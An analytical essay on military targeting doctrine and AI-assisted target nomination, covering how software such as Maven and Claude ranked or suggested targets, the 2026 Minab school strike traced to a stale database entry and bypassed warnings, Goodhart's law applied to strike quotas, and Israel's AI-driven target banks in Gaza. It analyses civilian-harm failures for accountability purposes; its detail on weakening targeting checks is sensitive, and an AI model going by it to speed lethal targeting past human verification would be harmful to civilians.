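Suppose software detects a missile launcher in a valley where nobody predicted one. Launchers of this type are already on the commander's priority list. The staff would strike it through dynamic targeting, but it is less clear whether the launcher counts as a planned or an unanticipated target.

Odom asks whether "unanticipated" describes a target that isn't on the priority list, or one that is on the list but turns up somewhere unexpected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff refer to targets not expected "in the operational environment", but don't say how large that environment is. The staff expected launchers in the country but not in the valley, so the launchers are unanticipated only if the environment is the valley.

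The launcher could also be an on-call target, if planners had prepared an attack on any launcher that appeared and expected to find one in time. It could instead be unplanned, if this particular launcher was on the target list but nobody expected a chance to hit it that day. NATO more simply classes the target as dynamic because nobody located it in time.

Odom also asks how far a target can be from its predicted position before it stops being deliberate. Would a sensor have to move a kilometre or two, or tens of kilometres? What if the staff have to clear new airspace, or a different aircraft carries out the strike? He thinks such changes suggest dynamic targeting, but finds no clear limit in American doctrine.

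A limit in kilometres would be hard to choose. A circle with a radius of one kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, and one with a radius of ten kilometres covers about 314. Analysts might have studied every farmhouse in the smaller circle, but probably not in the larger one. A staff with satellites could make the search area as large as a province, and then no launcher inside it would count as unanticipated, even though the staff would know no more about the farmhouses than before.

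The distance a target moves is also a poor guide to the danger to civilians. If the launcher moves 200 metres from an open field to a school playground, the crew may hardly need to change their route, but the staff would have to redo the estimate of civilian harm.

### A newly inferred command post

In the third case, software combines radio signals and vehicle movements and infers that a villa is an enemy command post. Nobody had suspected the villa, and an aircraft could strike it in two hours. The villa is an unanticipated target under every edition, though the staff can still pass it to deliberate targeting if the command post is likely to stay there.

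It is harder to say when the force came to know about the villa. Suppose the signals had been in the system for three weeks, but the program put them together only when an officer asked for command posts. Until then the force had the information, but no person had drawn the conclusion. The 2007 definition does not settle whether the force already knew about the villa. Under the 2018 definition the villa is not an unplanned target, because it was on neither list of validated targets.

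An inference like this can start the targeting process, but it shouldn't be the sole basis for a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require positive identification, based on observing and analysing the target's characteristics, before a strike. NATO divides positive identification into function and location, and asks for reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective. The program may have located the villa to within a metre while the villa's function is still a guess. A radio relay on the roof, or a family with several cars, might produce a similar pattern.

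### A target that keeps changing rank

The fourth case is the hardest to fit into the doctrine. Suppose a list has 100 targets and the force can strike 60 of them that day. The software ranks a radar station 55th at 6 a.m., 70th at 10 a.m. and 50th at 2 p.m., and an aircraft strikes it at 3 p.m.

In doctrine, a commander approves a target list for a set period. If the commander approved the six o'clock list and the staff assigned an aircraft to the radar station, the station is a planned target, and the later rankings are only advice. If the commander approved the ten o'clock list, the station's status is unclear. It was on the list, so it doesn't neatly fit the definition of an unplanned target, but it was below the cut line and nobody had scheduled an attack.

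If aircraft follow the latest ranking, the plan is never final, so doctrine provides no way to classify a target as planned or unanticipated. This scenario is plausible, since Tollast and colleagues write that the United States uses Maven to manage and "even automate" its targeting workflows. In NATO, the prioritised list is a formal order to the component commands, so a program that changed it without approval would be changing orders.

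The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2007 edition partly resolves this by allowing dynamic targeting to handle changes to planned targets as well as targets of opportunity. The radar station could then remain a planned target while the staff adjusted the attack. But someone would still have to know which version of the plan the commander had approved.

Constant reranking can also undermine the reason for an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one target can make a whole list ineffective. If planners want to cut off an army by destroying four bridges and the software drops one from the list, the army can cross there, and the strikes on the other three achieve little.

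### An old entry approved in minutes

In the last case, an officer asks for all the barracks in a district, and the software brings up an entry that analysts wrote ten years ago. Somebody approves it within minutes.

A building's presence in a military intelligence database doesn't show that anybody has judged it a valid target. The main American database, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff described it in 2018, covered installations and population centres, and held both the target lists and the no-strike lists. NATO has a similar database containing everything of intelligence interest in its area.

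If the barracks are already on the list of validated targets, they count as unplanned when the force hits them today and planned when they go into tomorrow's order. If nobody has validated them, an officer with the authority could do so in two minutes and put them in the same order, which would also make them planned. The barracks can therefore be labelled "planned", which sounds the most careful, even though they have the oldest evidence and received the least human attention of the five targets.

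Odom asks whether a deliberate target can "decay", and this case shows why the question matters for buildings as well as vehicles. American doctrine sets no age limit. NATO's public text doesn't either, although its definition of validation refers to continued compliance and NATO's database is supposed to be under constant review. The 2026 strike at Minab may be a real example of the problem.

### What depends on the label

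Whether a target counts as planned or unanticipated partly determines who must approve the strike. A more junior officer can often approve a dynamic strike, but in NATO, calling a target unanticipated can mean that someone more senior must approve it. The North Atlantic Council, the member governments' decision-making body, approves broad sets of targets for each operation. If an unanticipated target falls outside those sets, NATO requires its military headquarters to get approval before anyone acts. The villa might need a Council decision unless command posts were already in an approved set.

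Other approvals depend on the risk. In the US military, the most sensitive targets go to the Secretary of Defense or the President, whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic. NATO commanders likewise consider the type of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage before delegating authority to strike.

The link between deliberate targeting and vetting has weakened. In 2013 vetting was a standard check on the intelligence behind a target, and staff recorded the participants' votes in the target's folder. American guidance then especially stressed well-organised vetting in dynamic targeting, because there was so little time. Vetting is now optional, yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff still describe deliberate targeting as producing targets that are "properly vetted and validated". An officer who sees the word "planned" could easily assume that an outside agency has reviewed the target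 when none has.

NATO removed the word "vetting" from its doctrine in 2021 because it considers vetting a national responsibility. It requires deliberate targets to pass quality control, in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the information. Its description of dynamic targeting includes development, validation and prioritisation for unexpected targets, but not quality control.

NATO requires a folder for every target, whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic, and keeps the folders as operational records. It keeps information after an operation partly to answer allegations that its forces acted improperly. But if a target appeared two hours before the strike, its folder may contain little beyond the software's output and the approval.

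The label also affects what armed forces can learn from their strikes. In an invented example, a force carries out 60 planned strikes. In 40 of them, the targets went through every check, and one of those strikes killed civilians. The other 20 targets were old entries that somebody approved in minutes, and five of those strikes killed civilians. The official figures would show civilian deaths in 10 percent of planned strikes, which hides the difference between 2.5 percent after full checks and 25 percent after hurried ones.

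### Is it only a matter of scheduling?

One view is that the label only indicates when the staff should arrange aircraft, weapons and airspace. The doctrine gives this view good support. In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the two routes differ only in the fifth phase, when units plan and carry out their missions. Later editions make timing the main factor. Changing a target's label also adds no evidence about it, so moving the villa to the planned list would not make it safer to bomb.

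Odom wants a clearer distinction for another practical reason. A division that expects to strike mostly dynamic targets needs more teams of analysts, and should put the people who find targets next to those running the current battle. He also argues that a unit can't improve a process it doesn't assess. Both arguments concern how to organise a headquarters, and they hold even if the label doesn't show how carefully anyone checked a target.

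But many checks depend on the schedule, and a target that appears after the coordination board has met will miss the board's review. So the label affects which checks a target gets, even though it is defined by timing.

Before software could nominate targets at speed, the label roughly indicated how much checking had taken place. If a staff had known about a target for weeks, several people had usually worked on it. Software weakens that connection. The barracks have been in a database for ten years, but nobody has looked at them for more than a few minutes. The villa was unknown this morning, but six analysts could examine it for two hours before the strike and learn much more about it.

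Staff may also choose the label that causes them less trouble. If dynamic strikes attract awkward questions, they can add a hurried target to the order just before it closes. They can instead leave a target out of the order if the boards are slow, and strike it the next day as a target of opportunity.

### Classifying targets by the checks completed

A better system would keep the timing label for scheduling and separately record which checks people had completed. American doctrine already does something similar with the three stages of target development. The record would also need to show how old the evidence was, who had reviewed it independently and whether anyone had looked for civilians. The table applies this to the five cases.

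| Case | Label in American doctrine | What the staff may already have | What they still need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot proposed three weeks ahead | Planned, once staff schedule an attack | A folder and a board's approval | Whether the depot is still in use |
| Launcher in an unexpected valley | On-call, unplanned or unanticipated | Knowledge of this type of launcher | Whether this vehicle is one, and who is nearby |
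| Newly inferred command post | Unanticipated | A location and the software's reasoning | What the villa is, using a separate source, and who is inside |
| Radar station that keeps changing rank | Depends on which list the commander approved | A folder and a validation | Who approved the current ranking, and whether the strike still serves the plan |
| Barracks from a ten-year-old entry | Planned or unplanned | What analysts believed ten years ago | What the building is now, and who uses it |

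The main weakness is that people can complete a check without learning anything. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade went through several reviews, and a form would have shown most of them as complete. The record should therefore give the source each reviewer used and its date, so that a later reviewer could see that three confirmations all came from the same old map.

Records for urgent targets would often have gaps, which is acceptable if the commander can see them and decide whether the danger justifies striking anyway. If a launcher is preparing to fire, striking it without a second source may be reasonable. The same gap is much harder to defend for barracks that will still be there next week. If their record read "planned for Tuesday, last confirmed ten years ago", the commander would at least ask why nobody had looked again.

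## What went wrong at Minab in 2026?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. A preliminary military investigation found that the United States was responsible. The school was on a list of targets that staff had prepared in advance, so Minab is a case of deliberate targeting going wrong in a very fast campaign.

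The Pentagon seems not to have published its findings. Most of the detail comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations, and their accounts don't always agree.

### The pace of the campaign

The first figure to circulate was nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours. RBC-Ukraine's *US massive operation* traces it to a social media post by the Fox News correspondent Jennifer Griffin and, like the defence news site The War Zone, attributes the strikes to the US military. But the Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington think tank, gave nearly the same number for American and Israeli forces together, citing an unnamed official who spoke to Fox News. The American-only reading seems likelier because it follows the original post. Either way, the number of targets could be lower than 900, since a force may strike one air base several times.

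On 2 March, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a firmer figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. His remarks are in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, a transcript from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name). Caine mentioned Israel's attacks on hundreds of targets separately, so the figure appears to cover only American attacks.

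The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM) gives more than 11,000 targets for its own forces by 28 March, the 29th day. By 6 April, the 38th day, CENTCOM had raised the count to more than 13,000, so some reports slightly overstate the pace when they give 13,000 targets in about a month. The average fell from about 380 targets a day over the first 29 days to about 220 a day over the next nine. Airwars put the joint American and Israeli total at around 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, with each country accounting for roughly half.

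Caine attributed the opening attack to "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning". But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was built into the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if the software mostly retrieved and ranked places that analysts had entered in the databases years earlier. In that case, the first day's strikes were fast because they relied on old work, and their safety depended on whether anyone had kept that work up to date.

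Staff had some time to review targets during the 30 days the United States spent moving ships and aircraft into the region. At two hours per target, three reviewers on duty around the clock could have checked 1,000 targets in that time. But staff may not have known which targets they would need, or how many. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September, which found that the scale of the assault left staff with drastically less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. President Trump gave the final order less than ten hours before the attack began.

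### The strike on the school

The campaign began at 9:45 a.m. Iran time on a Saturday, an ordinary school day there. The school announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour's notice or less, and teachers stayed with the children. One teacher remembered the first missile hitting the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hitting less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room and telephoned their parents. The second missile hit that part of the building, and few of those inside survived.

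Bloomberg identified the weapons as Tomahawks, cruise missiles that the US Navy launches from ships and submarines. A Tomahawk has no crew who could notice a playground as it approaches the target, so nearly every check had to happen before launch.

The time of day also mattered, because the same mistaken strike at two in the morning would probably have killed far fewer people, perhaps nobody. Caine said the force attacked in daylight because of a "trigger event" that Israeli forces carried out. An estimate of civilian harm is supposed to account for the time of day, but staff who think a building is military have no reason to look up school hours.

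Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Iranian state media reported the highest, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths in March, and Klare reported more than 170. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, a figure Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated.

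In April the Minab county prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, after investigators used DNA to identify many of the dead. The prosecutor counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. The report of 168 children and 14 adults may have used the earlier total for all deaths as the number of children. Airwars includes a name from a government list in its minimum only when it finds independent confirmation, and it arrived at 157. The figures of 156 and 157 are the most reliable because they are based on names.

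### An entry nobody corrected

The school shared a block with buildings belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the school building had once been part of the base. Lowell writes in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances appeared complete by 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

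The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the military's basic records on foreign installations, still listed the building as military. Officers at Central Command used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike. Most accounts say the record described a naval facility or part of a base, but The Washington Post (2026) reported that the target list identified the building as a factory. An Iranian news agency described the school as part of a large complex that included a workshop for furniture and household appliances. This might explain the factory label, though nobody has shown a connection.

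Target development was the first check that should have caught the change to the site. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who chose targets.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The DIA is replacing it with an automated system called MARS, but the move is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When reporters asked about these problems, a DIA spokesperson referred only in general terms to the thorough work of its analysts.

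The rules for editing the database may have contributed. Only designated producers can change its controlled entries, so an analyst who spots a mistake needs someone else to act on it. The analyst who wrote the note may have assumed that was enough. Senator Tim Kaine has asked the Pentagon what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns, and what happens to a target after someone raises one.

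Later reviews didn't correct the error. Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target after the 2019 concern. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. As in Belgrade in 1999, reviewers could confirm that the target sheet matched the database, and that naval facilities are legitimate targets, without finding out what the building was.

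Lowell gives a slightly different account, in which staff may not look at a listed target again until somebody considers striking it. If so, some of the reviews Kaine refers to may have been little more than routine renewals. The dates and contents of the reviews would show whether they were, but the Pentagon hasn't released them.

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old images. Pictures from about 2019 would have been taken after the walls went up and the playground markings were visible from space. If that figure is right, old imagery can't be the whole explanation, and somebody either didn't look closely at the pictures or looked only for what the database described.

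A school should also be on the no-strike list, but it isn't publicly known whether this one was. MIDB held that list, at least in 2018, and a database that described the building as a naval facility was unlikely to list it as a school too. Searching the list might therefore have repeated the mistake. A map from outside the system would have been a better check. Kaine wrote that publicly available data clearly showed a school.

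### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July CNN reported, citing three people, that senior commanders had approved the strikes despite being warned that the intelligence behind potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the three said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Cohen later wrote that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

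The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams adds that they alerted officials that the intelligence needed vetting again, which is the purpose of revalidation. The software had flagged the information as old, but the system seems to have let commanders continue without a new check.

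Commanders could learn from these warnings that a record was old, but not that the building had become a school. A commander who sees the same warning on hundreds of targets may also stop paying attention to it. The analyst's 2019 note could have identified this particular building as a problem, but it was in a tool that the people choosing targets didn't see. If commanders had seen the note alongside the warning, the decision to go ahead would have been much harder to make, or at least to defend.

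It is also unclear whether anyone asked outside agencies for vetting, which is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but reporters could not establish whether the review included vetting. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. That may be right, but a naval building on a naval base doesn't look like a doubtful case, so a commander might have seen no need for vetting.

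Even vetting might have failed if the agencies had relied on the same DIA record. It would have been more likely to work if one of them had checked the tool containing the analyst's note, or a recent picture. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported in March that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. Investigators didn't yet know how the outdated data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA had newer information. Later reports about the 2019 note suggest that at least one person in the intelligence services had newer information.

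### Maven and the missing reviewers

With Maven, Central Command could build and vet proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation. "Vet" here may not mean the formal agency review. Central Command could have used the time saved to examine the targets, but it apparently did not do so at Minab.

Some people at Central Command had also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Some staff may have taken the absence of an alert as evidence that the record was sound, though nobody has shown that Maven was set up to check this. The experiments on automation bias mostly tested a different error, which is accepting a wrong answer from the software.

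CNN's account of embedded warnings is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account that the system failed to flag the problem. The warnings may have been in a different program from Maven, or may have covered the age of the data in general but not the contradictions in this record. Or senior commanders may have seen warnings that the staff relying on Maven did not. Each possibility would call for a different repair.

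Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable as a description of who owns the data, but old records could go unchecked if Palantir expected the military to find them while some in the military expected Maven to. The company has since added features to look for such problems.

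Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm might have provided another check. Congress created a Pentagon office for this work, and Michigan Public reports that Hegseth scaled it back. Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

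Suppose that team had received a list of 1,000 targets 30 days before the war and worked eight hours every day. Ten people could have spent a combined 2 hours 24 minutes on each target, while one person would have had about 14 minutes. This is only an illustration, since the real team had other duties and would not have examined every missile silo. Even 14 minutes might have been enough at Minab if the person had opened a recent satellite picture. But one person can't do this for 1,000 targets while also answering questions from a headquarters preparing for war.

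At the briefing on 2 March, Hegseth praised a campaign with "no stupid rules of engagement". The remark suggests how a junior officer who wanted to delay a strike to check the target again might have expected his superiors to respond. It doesn't show that the rules caused the Minab strike, since no rule allowed anyone to knowingly attack a school.

### Weighing the explanations

The strike could not have happened as it did without the wrong entry, but that entry explains only how the school became a candidate target. Commanders already knew that such records go out of date. During the war against Islamic State, some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. Deliberate targeting has later steps partly because the first analysts will sometimes be wrong, so a complete explanation must also cover why those steps failed.

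Haste is a well-supported explanation, because CNN's sources directly linked the bypassed warnings to the rush for targets. But the entry had been wrong for years before the rush and had passed several reviews, so more reviews of the same kind would probably have missed the error too. Heeding the warnings would instead have meant checking the evidence afresh, and a reviewer with a recent satellite image could have done that in minutes. The football pitch in Minab had been visible from space for eight years, unlike the displaced families in Hawija.

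The staffing explanation is plausible but harder to prove. The cuts removed people whose job was to ask about schools, but the entry was already wrong while the Pentagon still had those people, before Hegseth took office in 2025. The shortage of targeting specialists predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The shortage makes verification harder, but a commander who lacks reviewers can still strike fewer targets.

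Reliance on AI is the most disputed explanation. Former military officials and others told Semafor in March that people had caused the disaster, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). The public evidence partly supports them. The false record existed long before Maven could have used it, there is no public evidence that a program mistook the school for a naval building, and CNN's sources say senior commanders approved the strikes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, overstates the findings the article describes, in which overreliance on AI was one of several contributing failures.

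However, those comments to Semafor came months before the reports about Maven's role in building the lists. Human approval also doesn't rule out a problem with the software. If an officer approves a target because the program flagged no problem, the officer has made a mistake and also relied too much on the program. The statement that humans approved the school leaves out more useful information, which is how much each of them knew about the record.

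The best-supported of these explanations is that commanders used an old record after a warning that such records needed checking. Maven probably made this worse by letting a small staff assemble more targets than it could examine, and by leading some people to think the software was checking them. Outsiders cannot tell how much worse. Without Maven, Central Command might have struck fewer targets that day and left the school for later, or it might have copied the same entry from a spreadsheet.

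The school was a planned target under the timing definition, so none of this required a dynamic strike. People had apparently reviewed the target more than once. Minab resembles the invented case of the barracks with a ten-year-old entry, because the target had the label and paperwork of deliberate targeting, but nobody with authority over it had recently checked what it was.

### After the strike

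Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran had done it. Lowell traces that suggestion to an early American intelligence assessment that the missile was Iranian, which analysts dismissed almost immediately.

Battle damage assessment should have been the last check. Cohen reports that within a week analysts had completed the first two stages, which indicated that an American strike had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, normally from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered it.

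An American official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, because the initial review made clear that the case needed investigators from outside Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. This reason has some merit, since the DIA would have been reviewing an error in its own data. But one of Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time, and that the DIA's work could have served as evidence.

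The same source thought Pentagon leaders were trying to avoid embarrassment. In 2025 a third-stage assessment by the DIA had found that, contrary to Trump's claim, American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The finding angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Whatever the motive, Central Command restricted the interviews from the Minab investigation to a handful of officers while its forces were still striking Iran. Other staff choosing targets from the same databases therefore couldn't learn from the interviews.

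The unlinked tools and old records were not limited to Minab, and outsiders don't know how many of the other 13,000 targets had similar errors. Reporters would have been less likely to discover an error if a missile had hit a disused warehouse listed as a barracks, because there would have been no lists of dead children to investigate.

The investigating general, from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official later said it was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. AP (2026) noted in its early July reconstruction of the strike that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.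 On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report, though he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have been the cause.

According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. By early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had released it. Kaine had asked for answers by 14 August, including why the school stayed on the target list for years after an analyst had questioned it.

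## What happens when the number of targets becomes the measure of success?

General Caine announced that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, a total that presumably included the school at Minab. A count of targets struck doesn't distinguish a school from a missile battery, or an important battery from an abandoned one. That does little harm while the number only describes what happened, but once a commander wants it to be high, staff have a reason to add targets they would otherwise have left out.

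### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure of success becomes the goal, it stops being a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of French-ruled Hanoi, which paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

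*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four ways this can happen. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that the person in charge has a real goal but can act only on a stand-in for it. In war, the goal might be to stop the enemy from firing missiles, and the stand-in could be a software score for each building or the number of buildings hit.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error. Suppose software scores 10,000 buildings on how much they resemble a command post, partly by their radio traffic. The highest scorers will include real command posts, but also a taxi firm that happened to be busy that week. The top 50 will therefore be less likely, on average, to be command posts than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant think this happens with every imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking a basketball team by height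 alone. The paper describes this variant as probably the easiest to overcome, since people who know how noisy a score is can adjust for the error.

The extremal variant appears when people push a measure beyond the range in which it worked. The first 20 strikes on ammunition depots may each destroy thousands of the enemy's shells. If the enemy then spreads the remaining shells among barns, the next 40 strikes may destroy only a few crates each. The number of strikes has tripled, but the enemy's supply has barely changed since the twentieth. A measure can also fail because it was too simple. For example, the prediction of no civilian deaths at Hawija did not allow for the size of the second explosion.

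Causal failures come from the commander's own actions. A headquarters that lists the 20 buildings of an air base as separate targets instead of one raises its count by 19 without dropping an extra bomb. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of manipulation to a teacher changing pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, other people distort the measure. An enemy who knows what the sensors look for can put out dummy launchers, and each one destroyed adds to the commander's total. People on the commander's own side can also inflate the number if their careers depend on it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. An analyst who has to produce 20 nominations a day will probably look for easy ones.

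El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of chasing a measure depends on how often it differs from the goal by a very large amount. If such gaps are rare enough, pushing the measure higher eventually stops helping, but if they are more common, it can make things worse. Targeting looks closer to the harmful case, because many mistaken strikes probably waste a missile on an empty shed, but one at Minab killed more than 150 people.

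### An invented quota

In an invented example, software and analysts have produced 1,000 candidate targets. "Valid" here means only that a target is what the staff think it is. Of the 1,000, 50 are 95 percent likely to be valid, 150 are 80 percent likely and 800 are 40 percent likely. A careful commander might take only the best 50. One who needs 200 has to take the second group as well, and one who has promised 500 must add 300 from the third.

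| Targets taken | Expected valid targets | Expected errors | Share that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Best 200 | 167.5 | 32.5 | 16% |
| Best 500 | 287.5 | 212.5 | 42.5% |

Between the first row and the last, the number of targets rises tenfold, valid targets rise about sixfold, and errors rise 85-fold. Most of the errors come from the final 300 targets, 180 of which are invalid.

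A commander might still want those 120, and in a desperate enough war that could be defensible. But the commander would be deciding how many mistaken strikes to accept for each correct one, and a quota of 500 sets that ratio without anyone having to discuss it.

Checking would change the result a great deal. Suppose reviewers examine targets from the third group, catch three-quarters of the bad ones and never reject a good one. They would have to review about 545 candidates to find 300 that pass. The full list of 500 would then have about 386 valid targets and 114 errors. At two hours each, the reviews would take about 1,090 hours, or 45 reviewers working around the clock for a day. Both lists would still add 500 to the total, so a headquarters that reports only totals would get no credit for the extra work, and each rejection of a bad target would make the day's output look worse.

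The example assumes that the staff know the percentages. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, models can attach a likelihood to each identification, but the analyst and the commander also have to understand how the model reached that likelihood. If the screen shows only a ranked list, the 201st target looks much like the 200th, although it is half as likely to be valid.

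### From body counts to target banks

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to measure progress by, so they reported the number of enemy dead. Units had reason to inflate the figures and could count dead villagers as fighters. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025, International Review of the Red Cross) discusses another measure from the same war, the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored the government's control of each village using subjective reports and sometimes manipulated data. Critics use the term "McNamara fallacy", after the wartime American defence secretary Robert McNamara, for the assumption that what can't be counted doesn't matter. Dorsey argues that armed forces had this habit before AI, but that AI lets them indulge it faster and on a larger scale.

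Israel is the best-documented recent case, and its most striking numbers come from Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as chief of staff when he gave them in a 2023 Ynetnews interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. Kochavi said the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year. During the 2021 war, he said, a new targeting directorate with hundreds of soldiers and AI software produced 100 new targets a day, and Israeli forces attacked half of them.

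That would be a 730-fold increase, but it compares a whole year of earlier work with the busiest days of a war. According to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, Kochavi said while still in office that the intelligence directorate was producing as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, a twelvefold increase. The two statements may cover different areas and periods. The 2021 figure is roughly consistent with another official account. At 100 targets a day, with half attacked, 11 days of war would mean 550 targets attacked, and an Israeli intelligence commander later said that data science had helped the military hit 450.

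Kochavi was proud of how many targets Israel could produce. All Israel News quotes him on Israel's improved ability to "manufacture and produce targets". As evidence, he cited 200 attacks in 55 hours on the militant group Islamic Jihad in August 2022. He also told Ynetnews about a senior general who had complained that artificial intelligence doesn't win wars. After the 2021 war, Kochavi asked him, "So, what were you saying?" His evidence in that interview was the number of targets produced and attacked. Hamas survived the war and attacked Israel two years later, which supports the general's complaint.

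After the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel began bombing Gaza using a target bank it had built over years. The Washington Post reported in December 2024, citing two people familiar with the operation, that the bank ran low and the military used an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to refill it. By 2 November 2023, the military had announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, about 440 a day. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2024) quotes the Israeli Air Force's total of over 29,000 targets by 19 February 2024, or more than 210 a day over the whole period.

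The evidence that this pace put pressure on staff comes from an anonymous source interviewed by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and reported by Common Dreams. The source compared the work to a factory, with no time to look deeply into a target, and said staff felt that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This is almost exactly the incentive behind a cobra effect, but it is one person's account of how staff saw their work.

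The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Several said that before the war, analysts had to keep each entry in the target bank up to date and confirm it with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it. If a program called Lavender flagged someone as a likely militant, the rule had been to require two pieces of human intelligence. Two people said the military cut this to one at the start of the war, and a soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked without any corroboration. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

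The military also seems to have accepted more civilian deaths per strike. The Israeli human rights organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level Hamas member. Green Social Thought, which reposted +972's investigation of Lavender, gives a range of 15 to 20 and adds that the military had previously allowed none for such targets. A higher limit makes more targets available, because staff no longer have to reject a junior fighter who is at home with his family.

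The Israeli military told the Post that claims its AI endangers lives were "off the mark". It said the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", and that its assessments of civilian harm follow the law. An intelligence official added that an officer must approve every recommendation.

The reply addresses accuracy, but the +972 source complained about incentives. An officer can sign off on every target and still feel pressure to approve more. But the Post's evidence doesn't prove that a quota caused the cuts. After 7 October, anger and fear of further attacks could have had the same effect on an army with no numerical goal. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that the military wanted to keep up the pace after its prepared targets ran low and, according to several insiders, weakened its checks in the same months.

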